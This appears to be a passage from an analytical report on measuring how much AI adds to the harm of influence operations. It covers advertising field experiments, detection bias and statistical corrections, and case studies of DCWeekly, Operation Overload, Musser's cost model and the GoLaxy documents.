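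One objection to such experiments is that they test a single leaflet or advertisement, when real voters see hundreds. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by testing a whole campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertisements against Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It aimed them at about 1.7 million voters with moderate views and little political information, and withheld them from a randomly chosen group of about 288,000 similar voters. The targeted voters received an average of 754 impressions each.

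The trial found no clear change in average turnout, with an estimated fall of 0.06 percentage points and a 95% interval from a fall of 0.30 to a rise of 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reproduced these results. Using a machine-learning method designed to find groups that respond differently, they also found larger effects, including one on average turnout, but they did not think this undermined the original findings. The trial could not show whether anyone changed their vote.

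Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that Russia's Facebook advertisements could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to decide the 2016 election, because Russia spent about $150,000 on them, a sixtieth of Acronym's budget. This argument does not cover Russia's ordinary posts, which it did not pay to advertise.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which Meta removed political advertisements from volunteers' feeds for the six weeks before the vote. For some volunteers it removed all of them, and for others only those aimed at specific lists of people. The trial covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, including control groups whose feeds did not change. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

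The researchers detected no effect on knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, turnout or votes, and they could rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on most attitudes. An earlier experiment by many of the same researchers, *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024), found that staying off the platforms altogether in the last weeks of the campaign had little or no effect on people's political views.

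An effect too small to detect can still be worth paying for. Allcott and colleagues could not rule out that $1,000 of advertising gained a party up to 30 votes, while one estimate for television advertising is about six votes per $1,000. An influence operation that costs almost nothing to run could also be worthwhile even if its effect were too small to detect.

Eady and colleagues suggest that the effect of targeted advertising is an upper limit on what the agency's posts could have achieved. That seems reasonable for posts that people scroll past in a feed, but less certain for a persona that spends months in an online group, because members may trust an apparent friend more than an advertisement. Covert operators can also tell lies that a campaign would have to answer for, such as giving voters the wrong polling date.

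A small baseline also makes AI's contribution hard to measure. Suppose propaganda without AI persuades one voter in 800 and AI doubles this to one in 400. AI then accounts for half of the persuaded voters, an attributable fraction of 50%, but has changed only 125 votes per 100,000 people. An experiment comparing the two kinds of propaganda in a close election would need about 2.5 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming a simple comparison of vote shares. This is one reason experiments comparing AI and human persuasion usually measure opinions right after people read the messages, when effects are larger.

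### Who sees false content

The concentration that Eady and colleagues found is common. Budak and colleagues reviewed studies of false and extremist content on social media and concluded that most people see little of it, while a small minority with strong views seek it out. Around the 2016 election, articles from 490 untrustworthy websites made up 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites, and the fifth of Americans with the most conservative reading habits accounted for 62% of those articles' readership. When researchers also counted television, fake news sites made up only 0.1% of Americans' media consumption. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious sites.

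These studies mostly classify whole websites, so they count true articles on untrustworthy sites as false and miss false articles on sites that nobody has listed. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the results. Scientific American describes a vigorous debate and cites a commentary in Nature, which argues that online misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think. Low average exposure does not rule out serious harm among the few people who see a great deal of misinformation, and Budak and colleagues recommend that researchers and platforms concentrate on them. If an operation pushes a few hundred people towards violence, a survey of 1,500 voters will almost certainly miss it.

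The number of posts is a poor measure of the baseline for estimating AI's harm. If AI doubles the posts that reach the same 1% of users, exposure doubles, but the number of people who might change their minds may hardly increase. Spreading the original number of posts among people who had seen none could matter more.

### Where the evidence is thin

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and much of it from presidential elections, in which voters hear a great deal from other sources and most are already loyal to a party. The main studies followed people for one to eight months, so they could not detect gradual change over years. They measured opinions and votes, not intimidation or confusion. The results for primaries and ballot measures suggest that persuasion may be easier in countries where party loyalties are weak, but few researchers have tested this.

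Budak and colleagues expect more harm in countries with few reliable news outlets or little press freedom, where false content meets less competition. Platforms also protect these countries less. In 2020 Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, only 13% of them on content outside the United States. By 2021 it offered its services in 110 languages but had people reviewing content in only 70.

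Even less is known about conflicts. Shapiro found little direct evidence that influence operations have effects, but noted that researchers have hardly studied those in conflict settings. A rumour of an imminent attack might make people flee or retaliate within hours, and studies of voters don't show how often this happens. Using the American figures for conflicts would probably set the baseline too low, which could lead an analyst to overstate AI's share of the harm.

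### When the baseline moves

The baseline also changes as platforms and governments do more or less to stop influence operations. After Twitter suspended many of the Internet Research Agency's accounts in early 2017, the number active each day fell from about 300 to 100. Facebook changed its policies after the 2016 election, and YouTube changed its own in 2019. Budak and colleagues think the problems may have been worse before these changes.

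The number of covert online campaigns by states has changed too. According to CREST, it peaked in 2018, and by 2023 only China and Russia were starting new ones. Many governments had probably given up on running campaigns abroad before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the drop between 2018 and 2023 is weak evidence that AI made influence operations rarer.

Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reported in August 2025 that the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the State Department had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign operations. In the same article Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, said AI had given foreign operators unprecedented speed and scale. If operations do more harm after 2025, AI may be the reason, or they may last longer because fewer people are looking for them. The number of known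 operations could fall while the harm rises. *Misinformed about misinformation* describes how universities have closed research centres after lawsuits and platforms have stopped sharing data, so outside researchers are less able to fill the gap.

One way to separate the two causes is to compare changes over time instead of totals. In the example at the start of this section, the operation that adopted AI went from misleading 1,000 people a month to 1,500. Suppose the similar operation without AI went from 960 to 1,200, a rise of 25%, because governments had cut their investigations. If the cuts helped both operations by the same proportion, the first would have reached 1,250 without AI. AI then accounts for 250 of the 1,500 people misled each month, or 17%. With only a before-and-after comparison, we would attribute the full increase of 500 to AI.

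This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, fails if the cuts did not help both operations equally. Investigators who look for copied text mainly catch operations without AI, so dismissing these investigators would help those operations most. The 25% rise would then overstate how much the cuts helped the operation that uses AI, and the method would understate AI's effect. The cuts might also make AI more harmful, for instance by leaving nobody to check on a network of convincing fake personas.

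## Counting AI use and correcting for what goes undetected

Levin's formula needs p, the proportion of influence operations that use AI, but investigators can count only the operations they find. If 40% of those used AI and an analyst takes that as p, a relative risk of 1.2 gives the same 7.4% as before. The true p could be 18% if AI makes operations easier to find, which would give 3.5%, or 67% if AI makes them harder to find, which would give 11.8%.

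### What each source can see

AI developers can read the prompts that operators send to their models. OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, for example, draws on a document that operators uploaded to ChatGPT, which explained how they planned to keep their Facebook accounts from being linked. But a developer sees only the operations that used its own models. OpenAI also found a group of X accounts that amplified one operation's posts and falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. People or another company's model may have written their posts, and OpenAI could not tell which from its own records. The report also notes that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises open-weight models that operators run themselves, so no developer has a record of their use. Because every operation in a developer's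 report used AI, these reports have no comparison group and cannot show what share of influence operations use it.

Social media companies can see when an account was created, where it logs in from and which other accounts it acts with. This lets them find operations whether or not the operations use AI, but they usually can't tell which tool wrote a post. According to *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation* (Thomas, 2024), most credible attributions of social media activity to governments come from platforms or law enforcement, because outsiders lack this internal data.

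Outsiders can badly misjudge who is behind a network of accounts and why. In August 2024 at least 37 X accounts posted similar messages in support of Linda Reynolds, a former Australian defence minister who was suing a former member of her staff for defamation. Hardly anyone saw the original posts, but users noticed their stilted wording and mocked them in screenshots that reached hundreds of thousands of people. Within two days the national media were speculating that a foreign state was responsible, and Reynolds's lawyer told the court that a foreign state might be targeting her. Thomas found a crude bot network that commented on whatever was in the news, probably so that its owners could sell the accounts as fake followers. Anyone compiling cases from news reports could have wrongly recorded it as a foreign influence operation that used AI.

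Fact-checkers look at false content however it was made, so they can compare AI with other methods. But they choose claims that have spread and that they can disprove, which excludes a covert campaign that spreads true stories. They also count items rather than operations, and many have nothing to do with influence. *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026), a monthly report from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) network of fact-checkers, includes both fake images of Ukrainians being dragged to the front and fake videos of floods in Nepal and Tibet, which people probably shared to earn money.

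Press trackers depend on what journalists find newsworthy. The Abundance Institute's *Part V* describes a database of about 46,000 articles from US outlets, each containing at least one keyword on deception, one on AI and one on the 2024 election. The database measures press attention, so one robocall with a cloned voice can add hundreds of articles, while a network of fluent fake accounts that nobody notices adds none.

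Automated detectors, which estimate whether AI made an image, recording or text, can scan items that no person has questioned, but they make mistakes in both directions and cannot tell a joke from a deception. According to Raina's *Year of elections*, India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit uses detectors on suspicious audio and video that people send it over WhatsApp, and refers an item to outside experts if at least three tools indicate AI. The unit uses "cheapfake" for crude edits even when the voice is synthetic, so an item it counts as a cheapfake may count as AI in another database.

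### Counts with a comparison group

To estimate AI's share, researchers must look for AI and non-AI items in the same way. The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, did this for viral falsehoods about the 2024 US election and found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI content. Kapoor and Narayanan report that ratio in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, along with two from Asia. An Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh cheap fakes were over 20 times as common. These ratios imply that AI accounted for about one in eight fabricated or altered items in the United States, one in eleven in India and fewer than one in 21 in Bangladesh.

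In the final American tally, from the News Literacy Project's *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*, only 6% of 941 falsehoods involved AI. That is less than one in eight because the 941 include claims with no image or recording, among them 147 bare assertions. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections. The AI count leaves out content on other subjects, but the total apparently includes it, so the figure probably understates AI's share of political misinformation.

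Two larger studies use Community Notes, a system in which users of X write corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) took every post with a note that raters had found helpful and used a language model to check whether the note mentioned AI. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) studied notes on images and videos, including notes that raters had not found helpful, and used a model that could process the image or video as well as the note.

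Chrysidis and colleagues found that about 40% of the notes on AI images never say explicitly that AI made them. If the same proportion held for the notes that Drolsbach and colleagues read, and their language model did not identify AI use from other clues, the true share of their posts that used AI would be about 12% instead of 7.3%.

EDMO surveys its fact-checkers every month, and 38 organisations replied for December 2025 (EDMO, *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise*, 2026). ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) summarises a sample of claims that debunking organisations around the world have checked.

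| Source | Items counted | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Literacy Project | 941 falsehoods about the US election | 2024 | 6% |
| Drolsbach and colleagues | 82,076 misleading posts on X | January 2023 to January 2025 | 7.3% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | 66,135 notes on images on X | to January 2026 | 16.3% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | 86,131 notes on videos on X | to January 2026 | 12.8% |
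| EDMO | 1,605 European fact-checks | December 2025 | 16% |
| EDMO | 1,525 European fact-checks | September 2026 | 15% |
| ImageWhisperer | 867 fact-checked claims worldwide | April 2026 | 34% |
| ImageWhisperer | 379 fact-checked claims worldwide | May 2026 | 25% |

AI use has probably grown since 2024, but that does not explain all of the variation. In May 2026, ImageWhisperer's share was 25%, while EDMO's was about 11%. Both are shares of fact-checked claims, so most of the gap must come from which claims each collected and what each counted as AI. None of these figures is an estimate of p, because an operation may produce thousands of posts or none that anyone checks.

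### Unequal chances of detection

Suppose investigators know of 150 influence operations, 60 of which (40%) used AI. If they detect 60% of the operations that use AI and only 20% of those that don't, there must be 100 operations that use AI and 450 that don't. The true share that use AI is then 100 out of 550, or about 18%.

An analyst needs only the ratio between the two detection rates to make this correction. Among known operations, 60 use AI and 90 don't, so the odds of AI use are 0.67. Investigators are three times as likely to find an operation that uses AI as one that doesn't, so the true odds are 0.67 divided by 3, or 0.22, which is again a share of 18%. The analyst needs the individual rates only to estimate the total number of operations.

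AI operations might be easier to find because developers search their own records for them, in addition to what platforms do. Careless use of a chatbot also attracts attention, as it did in the Reynolds case. But AI operations can also be harder to find, because a search for copied text misses varied wording and a reader has no reason to report a fluent comment that sounds like a neighbour's. If investigators find 20% of the operations that use AI and 60% of the rest, the same 60 and 90 known cases imply 300 operations that use AI and 150 that don't, so the true share using AI is 67%.

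Community Notes provide some evidence of bias in both directions. A note appears under a post only when raters who usually disagree reach a consensus. Chrysidis and colleagues found that this happened for 36% of AI videos and about 30% of other misleading videos. Counting only videos whose notes reached consensus would therefore put AI's share at nearly 16%, compared with about 13% among all videos with notes. But AI videos waited a median of 11.3 hours for their first note, compared with 9.1 hours for genuine videos with false captions. If people are slower to notice AI videos, they may never notice some of them. The study also left out posts that their authors or X had since removed, and nobody knows how many of those used AI.

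AI probably escapes notice most often in text. Based on figures from Drolsbach and colleagues, AI made about 9% of the misleading posts with an image or a video, but only 3% of those without. People may prefer to use AI for pictures, but a note-writer can also point to a misshapen hand in a picture or find the original photograph, whereas a well-written paragraph offers no such evidence. The researchers acknowledge that some misleading AI posts probably go undetected.

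Nobody has measured how detection rates differ between influence operations that use AI and those that don't, so an analyst should report a range. For example, if fact-checkers are three times as likely to pick up a falsehood made with AI as one made without it, EDMO's 15% corresponds to a true share of about 6%. If they are a third as likely, the true share is about 35%.

### Correcting for detector error

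Even among the items that someone examines, some labels will be wrong. A detector's sensitivity is the proportion of AI items that it flags, and its specificity is the proportion of other items that it correctly leaves unflagged. The share it flags, or apparent share, mixes correct flags with false alarms:

apparent share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

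true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% flags 10% of posts, the true share made with AI is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. Among 1,000 posts, it has caught 55 of the 91 made with AI and wrongly flagged 45 of the other 909, so the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. If it flags 6%, the true share is 0.01 / 0.55, or about 2%, and 49 of its 60 flags are false alarms.

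When the share of AI posts is low, the estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity is 94% instead of 95%, an apparent share of 6% means there may be no AI posts at all, and if it is 97%, the estimated share is about 5%. The formula also magnifies sampling error, because dividing by 0.55 turns an error of one percentage point in the apparent share into 1.8 points in the estimate.

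Real detectors are often much worse than this example. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-made. The most accurate was GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, which flagged 55% of the AI images and 15% of the genuine ones. If 16.3% of a set of images were made with AI, this model would flag nearly 22%, and more than half of those would be genuine. If it flagged less than 15% of a set, the corrected estimate would be negative, which can only mean that the error rates are wrong for that set or the sample is too small.

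Requiring several detectors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more AI content. Three independent detectors, each as accurate as GPT-5-mini, would all flag only 0.3% of genuine images, but also only 17% of AI images. In practice, the drops in false alarms and in detection would probably both be smaller, because similar images tend to fool different detectors. The error rates must also match the medium. Raina notes that tools sometimes struggle with AI-generated speech, especially under music or background noise, so a sensitivity measured on images would be wrong for audio clips.

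People mislabel things too. WIRED's 2024 list of election deepfakes included a video made with a hired actor. The News Literacy Project's *Track the trends* describes users who dismissed genuine photographs of crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies as AI-generated. Donald Trump made the same false claim about a Harris crowd and about a compilation of his own gaffes, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The Rogan-Gladen formula works for human labels as well, if someone has checked a sample carefully enough to estimate the error rates.

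The formula corrects only for labelling errors among items that investigators have already found, so an analyst must still adjust for unequal detection. In the example where an apparent 10% became 9%, the true share would be about 3% if investigators were also three times as likely to find AI items as other items.

### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. Capture-recapture applies the same idea to any two lists of the same kind of thing. WIRED's list of AI use in the 2024 elections had 78 cases, and one by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had 133. Suppose, to illustrate, that 39 cases were on both lists.

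WIRED would then have found 39 of the German Marshall Fund's 133 cases, or 29%. If it found 29% of all cases, there were 78 / 0.29, or about 266. The usual way to write this is to multiply the sizes of the two lists and divide by the overlap:

78 × 133 / 39 = 266

Together the two lists would contain 172 different cases, leaving 94 that neither had found. Chance alone would give the total of 266 a 95% interval of roughly 215 to 310.

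The calculation assumes that both lists cover the same population and that compilers recognise a case that appears on both. If the lists describe the same deepfake so differently that nobody matches the entries, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. The German Marshall Fund began collecting in September 2023, so its list may include cases from before WIRED started looking. The wrongly logged actor video would also have inflated the total.

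The most important assumption is that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails when both lists rely on the same press coverage. Suppose there were 500 cases, newspapers reported only 160 of them, and both compilers worked from newspapers. If each picked cases at random from those 160, about 65 would be on both lists, and the formula would give 78 × 133 / 65, or about 160. It would correctly estimate how many cases reached the newspapers but miss the other 340. The interval around the estimate would not reflect this error, because it accounts only for chance.

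Lists can also overlap too little. If one compiler read mainly Asian newspapers and the other mainly European ones, the formula would overestimate the total.

The method would work better with lists based on different kinds of evidence. A developer finds operations by their prompts, and a platform finds them by how their accounts behave. OpenAI noted that X appeared to have suspended a group of the fake accounts OpenAI was studying without any input from it, and the calculation needs this kind of independent overlap. If the two companies exchange leads, their lists are no longer independent. Both would also tend to miss an operation that used an open-weight model to write messages for private groups.

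Capture-recapture could also provide an estimate of the missing ratio of detection rates. A platform and a team of outside investigators could each list the operations they had found, with and without AI. The share of the investigators' AI cases that the platform had also found would estimate the platform's detection rate for operations that use AI, and the share of their non-AI cases that it had found would estimate its rate for operations that don't. Developers' reports can't be used for this because they only include operations that use AI.

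### Interpreting changes over time

The number of known AI cases can rise because operators use AI more, because more people are looking, or because detection tools have improved. If known cases rise from 100 to 180, there may be 80% more operations that use AI. There may also have been 500 such operations in both years, with investigators finding 20% in the first and 36% in the second.

Using AI's share of items instead of a count helps if extra searching increases AI and non-AI items by the same proportion. The number of claims in ImageWhisperer's sample fell from 867 in April 2026 to 379 in May. The number of false claims in the world presumably did not halve in a month, so the collection must have changed, and the 68% fall in AI claims is weak evidence of how much people used AI. But the AI share also fell, from 34% to 25%, which a smaller collection would not cause unless its mix had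 changed too.

News events change the mix of false stories that fact-checkers cover. EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025) reported that AI content had led the false news about a war for the first time. In March 2026, after war with Iran had broken out again, 39% of the network's 1,690 fact-checks were about it, according to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026). The AI share rose by four percentage points between May and June 2026, to 15%. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to a craze for AI videos of football fans, many of them sexualised. AI use did increase, but hardly any of the increase came from influence operations.

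Over a longer period, EDMO's share barely changed, from 16% in December 2025 to 15% in September 2026. AI use may have levelled off, or fact-checkers may have missed more of it as the fakes improved. If they were as likely to find AI-made falsehoods as others in December, but only three quarters as likely by September, the true share rose from 16% to 19%.

Detectors lose accuracy as image generators improve. Chrysidis and colleagues found that RINE, a specialised detector, caught 75% of AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025, while its false alarm rate stayed at around 31%. If AI made 20% of images in both periods, RINE would flag about 40% of the early images and 33% of the late ones, which would look like a decline in AI use. An analyst who corrected the later figure using the 2023 detection rate of 75% would estimate that AI made only 4% of the late images.

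Product release dates offer a partial check. Notes on AI images rose after OpenAI made GPT-4o image generation available to free users in April 2025, and notes on AI videos rose after the release of the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. Gradual improvements in searching would not cause jumps on those dates. But a well-publicised release also makes people more suspicious of images and videos, and note-writers increasingly cite chatbots such as Grok as evidence that an image is fake, so better access to AI may increase detection along with use.

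To separate the causes, researchers could draw a random sample of posts from each period and have people check every sample closely and with equal effort. Applying the same automated detector to every period takes less work, but RINE's results show that a fixed method can become less sensitive every year. Researchers therefore need to measure the detector's error rates separately for each period before they apply the Rogan-Gladen formula.

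## Measuring the effect of AI on cost and output

Counting the operations that use AI gives p in Levin's formula. The other quantity, RR, depends on what AI does for those operations. Researchers can measure AI's effect on production more directly than its other effects. An operator might use AI to publish more, or the same amount for less money. The best evidence from a real operation comes from DCWeekly, a Russian-linked website whose operators switched to AI on a date researchers could identify.

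### DCWeekly before and after AI

DCWeekly posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists. Its operators used it to publish more than a dozen fabricated stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, so that other people could cite them. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one about President Zelensky buying luxury yachts. The site's thousands of other articles came from real outlets and were probably there to make it look genuine.

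Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied the site in a 2025 paper, *Generative Propaganda*, which has the same title as the study of India and Taiwan. They collected the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied articles word for word, mostly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the outlet's name with their own. After that date, the articles kept the facts, quotations and pictures of their sources but used new wording. One included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other stray notes showed that the operators had asked for a pro-Republican slant and had used AI to score source articles for importance.

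The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch. Based on the totals, it published roughly 65 to 80 a day before the switch and 160 to 190 after. If AI caused the whole rise, 58% of the later articles would not have existed without it.

The researchers measured the range of topics with a statistical model that sorted the site's vocabulary into 28 topics and estimated how much of each article belonged to each one. They then calculated each article's entropy, which is zero if the article falls entirely within one topic and rises as it mixes more of them. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose with every other number of topics they tried, from 4 to 48. If they used natural logarithms, an article split 92% to 8% between two topics would score about 0.29, and one split 83% to 17% would score about 0.45.

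This average describes the mix within a typical article, so it is weak evidence that the site as a whole covered a wider range of topics. A site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero. A separate comparison of June with October 2023 shows more clearly what changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and the score for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39.

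The researchers also tested whether readers responded differently to the AI articles. They randomly chose ten articles from each period about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and showed them to American adults in a survey. The final analysis included 880 people, who rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant.

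Credibility differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513). This implies that the survey could rule out a difference of more than about 0.05, which is a fifth of a point on the original five-point scale. However, the margins of error accounted for repeated answers from the same respondent, but apparently not for the use of only ten articles to represent thousands. A different ten might have given a somewhat different result.

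### What else changed in 2023

Output fell sharply in the two months before the switch. To avoid exaggerating the rise, Wack and colleagues took the busier months before the fall as their baseline, but this doesn't explain the fall. The operators may have slowed down to prepare the new system. Or they may have lost staff or money and then regained them, in which case output would have recovered without AI. The researchers also found a significant increase using a regression discontinuity analysis, which tests for a jump at a given date. Such an analysis usually relies most on the weeks nearest the date, and the weeks just before the switch were unusually quiet.

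The operators changed their sources at the same time, to Fox News and several Russian state outlets. Wack and colleagues mostly treat this as something AI made possible, because a model could translate Russian articles and add the cynical tone that a Fox News story lacked. If they are right, the extra articles count towards AI's effect. But copying an article takes almost no work, so a shortage of writers probably did not limit the site to 65 to 80 articles a day, and the operators could have copied from more outlets without AI. Wack and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out other internal changes.

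Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, 17 days after the switch, and the war gave news sites more to publish. The researchers checked whether the war explained the increased focus on guns and crime by adjusting for how strongly each article concerned Israel or Ukraine, and the increase remained. This adjustment does not show whether the war raised the number of articles. Comparing the spring with only the 17 days between the switch and the attack would avoid that problem, but the period is short.

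DCWeekly is only one site, and researchers could date its switch to AI partly because its operators carelessly published the model's notes. More careful operators might gain more or less from AI. After the BBC exposed DCWeekly in December 2023, similar sites that used AI appeared under the names of other American cities. This suggests the operators thought their method worked, but sites that use AI from the start have no earlier period without AI for comparison.

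A stronger study would use difference-in-differences, comparing the change in DCWeekly's output with the change at sites that never adopted AI. If those sites published 1.5 times as much in the autumn of 2023 as in the spring, AI would have multiplied DCWeekly's output by only 1.6 and would account for 38% of its later articles. Studying sites that adopted AI at different times would also help. If output rose at ten sites just after each one switched, in ten different months, a single war could not explain all ten rises. Operators might still switch as part of a planned expansion, so researchers would need to check that output was steady before each switch, which it was not at DCWeekly.

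Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that sends fake material to newsrooms and fact-checkers, provides a second before-and-after comparison. According to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, researchers found 230 separate items from the year to June 2024 and 587 from a later eight-month period, most of them made with the help of AI. The monthly rate rose from 19 items to 73. But the later count comes from the third report in a series, CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, and the investigators by then knew what to look for, so some of the rise may come from better searching. The campaign had also recently spread to TikTok. It is unclear how many people saw the extra items, and ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, called the campaign's influence "underwhelming".

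### Musser's cost model

An operator's spending has to be estimated separately from the number of articles it publishes. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates the cost of writing short social media posts with and without a language model. With the model, a person reads its drafts and posts the usable ones. The wages and writing speeds come from job adverts and news reports about Russian troll farms, and the reviewing speed comes from studies of programmers who use AI.

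| Quantity | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage (w) | $1.41 to $9.53 | $5.47 |
| Posts a person writes per hour (L) | 5 to 25 | 15 |
| Speed of reviewing drafts, as a multiple of writing speed (α) | 2 to 10 | 6 |
| Model cost per draft (IC) | $0.0006 to $0.024 | about $0.01 |

A post written by a person costs w / L. If u is the share of drafts that are usable, a post written with AI costs:

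(w / (αL) + IC) / u

At the midpoints, a post written by a person costs 36 cents. Generating an AI draft costs one cent, and reviewing it costs 6.1 cents in wages. If three in four drafts are usable, each usable post costs 9.4 cents, 74% less than one written by a person.

Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times with random values from these ranges. On average, AI became cheaper than human writers once 25% of drafts were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. With 75% usable, an operator saved about $3 million over ten million posts. The interval for that saving is wide, from $430,000 to $9.4 million, mainly because wages and writing speeds are uncertain.

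Lower model prices hardly change these results. In 2023, a post of about 40 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) cost a quarter of a cent from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model. Musser's upper limit was ten times higher, to allow for operators who ran their own models. Capable models are far cheaper now, but even a price of zero would only lower the cost of each usable post from 9.4 cents to 8.1 at the midpoints of Musser's ranges, raising the saving from 74% to 78%. Averaged over the ranges, the saving on ten million posts would rise from about $3.1 million to $3.2 million.

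Nearly all of the remaining cost is paying a person to read the drafts. An operator who trusted a model enough to post its drafts unread would save almost all of the 36 cents. An up-to-date estimate therefore depends far more on how much checking operators still do than on what they pay for a model.

The saving also depends on whether the operator had been paying people to write. DCWeekly's operators had been copying articles, so they had few wages to save. Rewriting articles with AI may have raised their cost per article, but it gave them original text. For other operators, writing may be a small part of the budget, since Musser notes that maintaining fake accounts often costs more. If writing takes a fifth of the budget, a 74% saving on writing cuts the total by about 15%. The harm may depend more on how an operator uses that money than on the saving itself.

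Musser also estimated whether AI companies could deter propagandists by monitoring their customers. Each time a company closes an account, the operator loses between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average. If the company catches 1% of drafts, that adds about 9 cents to the cost of each usable post, a third of what the operator saves by using AI when the estimates are set to the midpoints of their ranges. Musser found that a company would have to catch about 4% of drafts to make human writers cheaper, with an interval from 0.9% to 12%.

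Monitoring is a much weaker threat to an operator who can switch to an open-weight model, which nobody monitors. Musser found that when the open model produces 90% as many usable drafts as the monitored one, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign. The same paper lists an added cost of $740,000 for a case in which the two models are even closer, with 70% and 75% of drafts usable. Musser's equation gives about $100,000 for that case, so the higher figure appears to be a mistake.

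### GoLaxy and commercial influence work

Musser had only scattered reports about Russian firms to work from. In 2025, a much larger set of documents emerged from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* puts the company's staff at nearly 1,000. A disgruntled employee apparently leaked the 399 pages, which Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson have published in *The GoLaxy Documents*, a Vanderbilt University archive.

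The documents, which the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab has analysed, describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that follows political debate, picks out influential people, drafts messages and posts them through fake accounts. One project was meant to create at least 100 virtual personas that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English, according to The Online Citizen's summary of the analysis, *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

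These are plans and sales claims, and GoLaxy denies building a bot network or doing any election work. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that most of the dated files are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, and that it is unclear whether GoLaxy ever used the system to generate and distribute propaganda automatically.

Some of the evidence that GoLaxy uses generative AI comes from outside the leak. In the podcast *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), Goldstein explained that the company's diagrams show older kinds of neural network. He and Benson inferred a move to generative AI partly from the company's website, which mentioned a partnership with the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Axios reported that GoLaxy had built personas with tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model, and allegedly used them to counter opposition to Hong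 Kong's 2020 security law and before Taiwan's election in January 2024. DeepSeek did not release that model until January 2025, so GoLaxy cannot have used it in either campaign.

Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, places GoLaxy within a large Chinese industry that monitors and steers public opinion, mostly for local governments, hospitals and other domestic clients. She finds that people still run most of the industry's systems and that fully automatic ones seem to be largely at the testing stage. She expects AI to help these firms most in their work abroad, because few of their staff write foreign languages well. But the documents show that GoLaxy was short of money and struggled to create fake accounts on Facebook. To avoid detection, it made each account behave more like a real person, which takes more work. Doublethink Lab could confidently link only four accounts to the company.

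GoLaxy was already selling software to monitor public opinion in 2009, so AI did not bring it into the market. C. Shawn Eib, an investigator at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, told Axios that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services. The GoLaxy papers can't be used to test that claim, which would require a count of firms founded before and after 2022 and a way to tell which ones needed AI to start.

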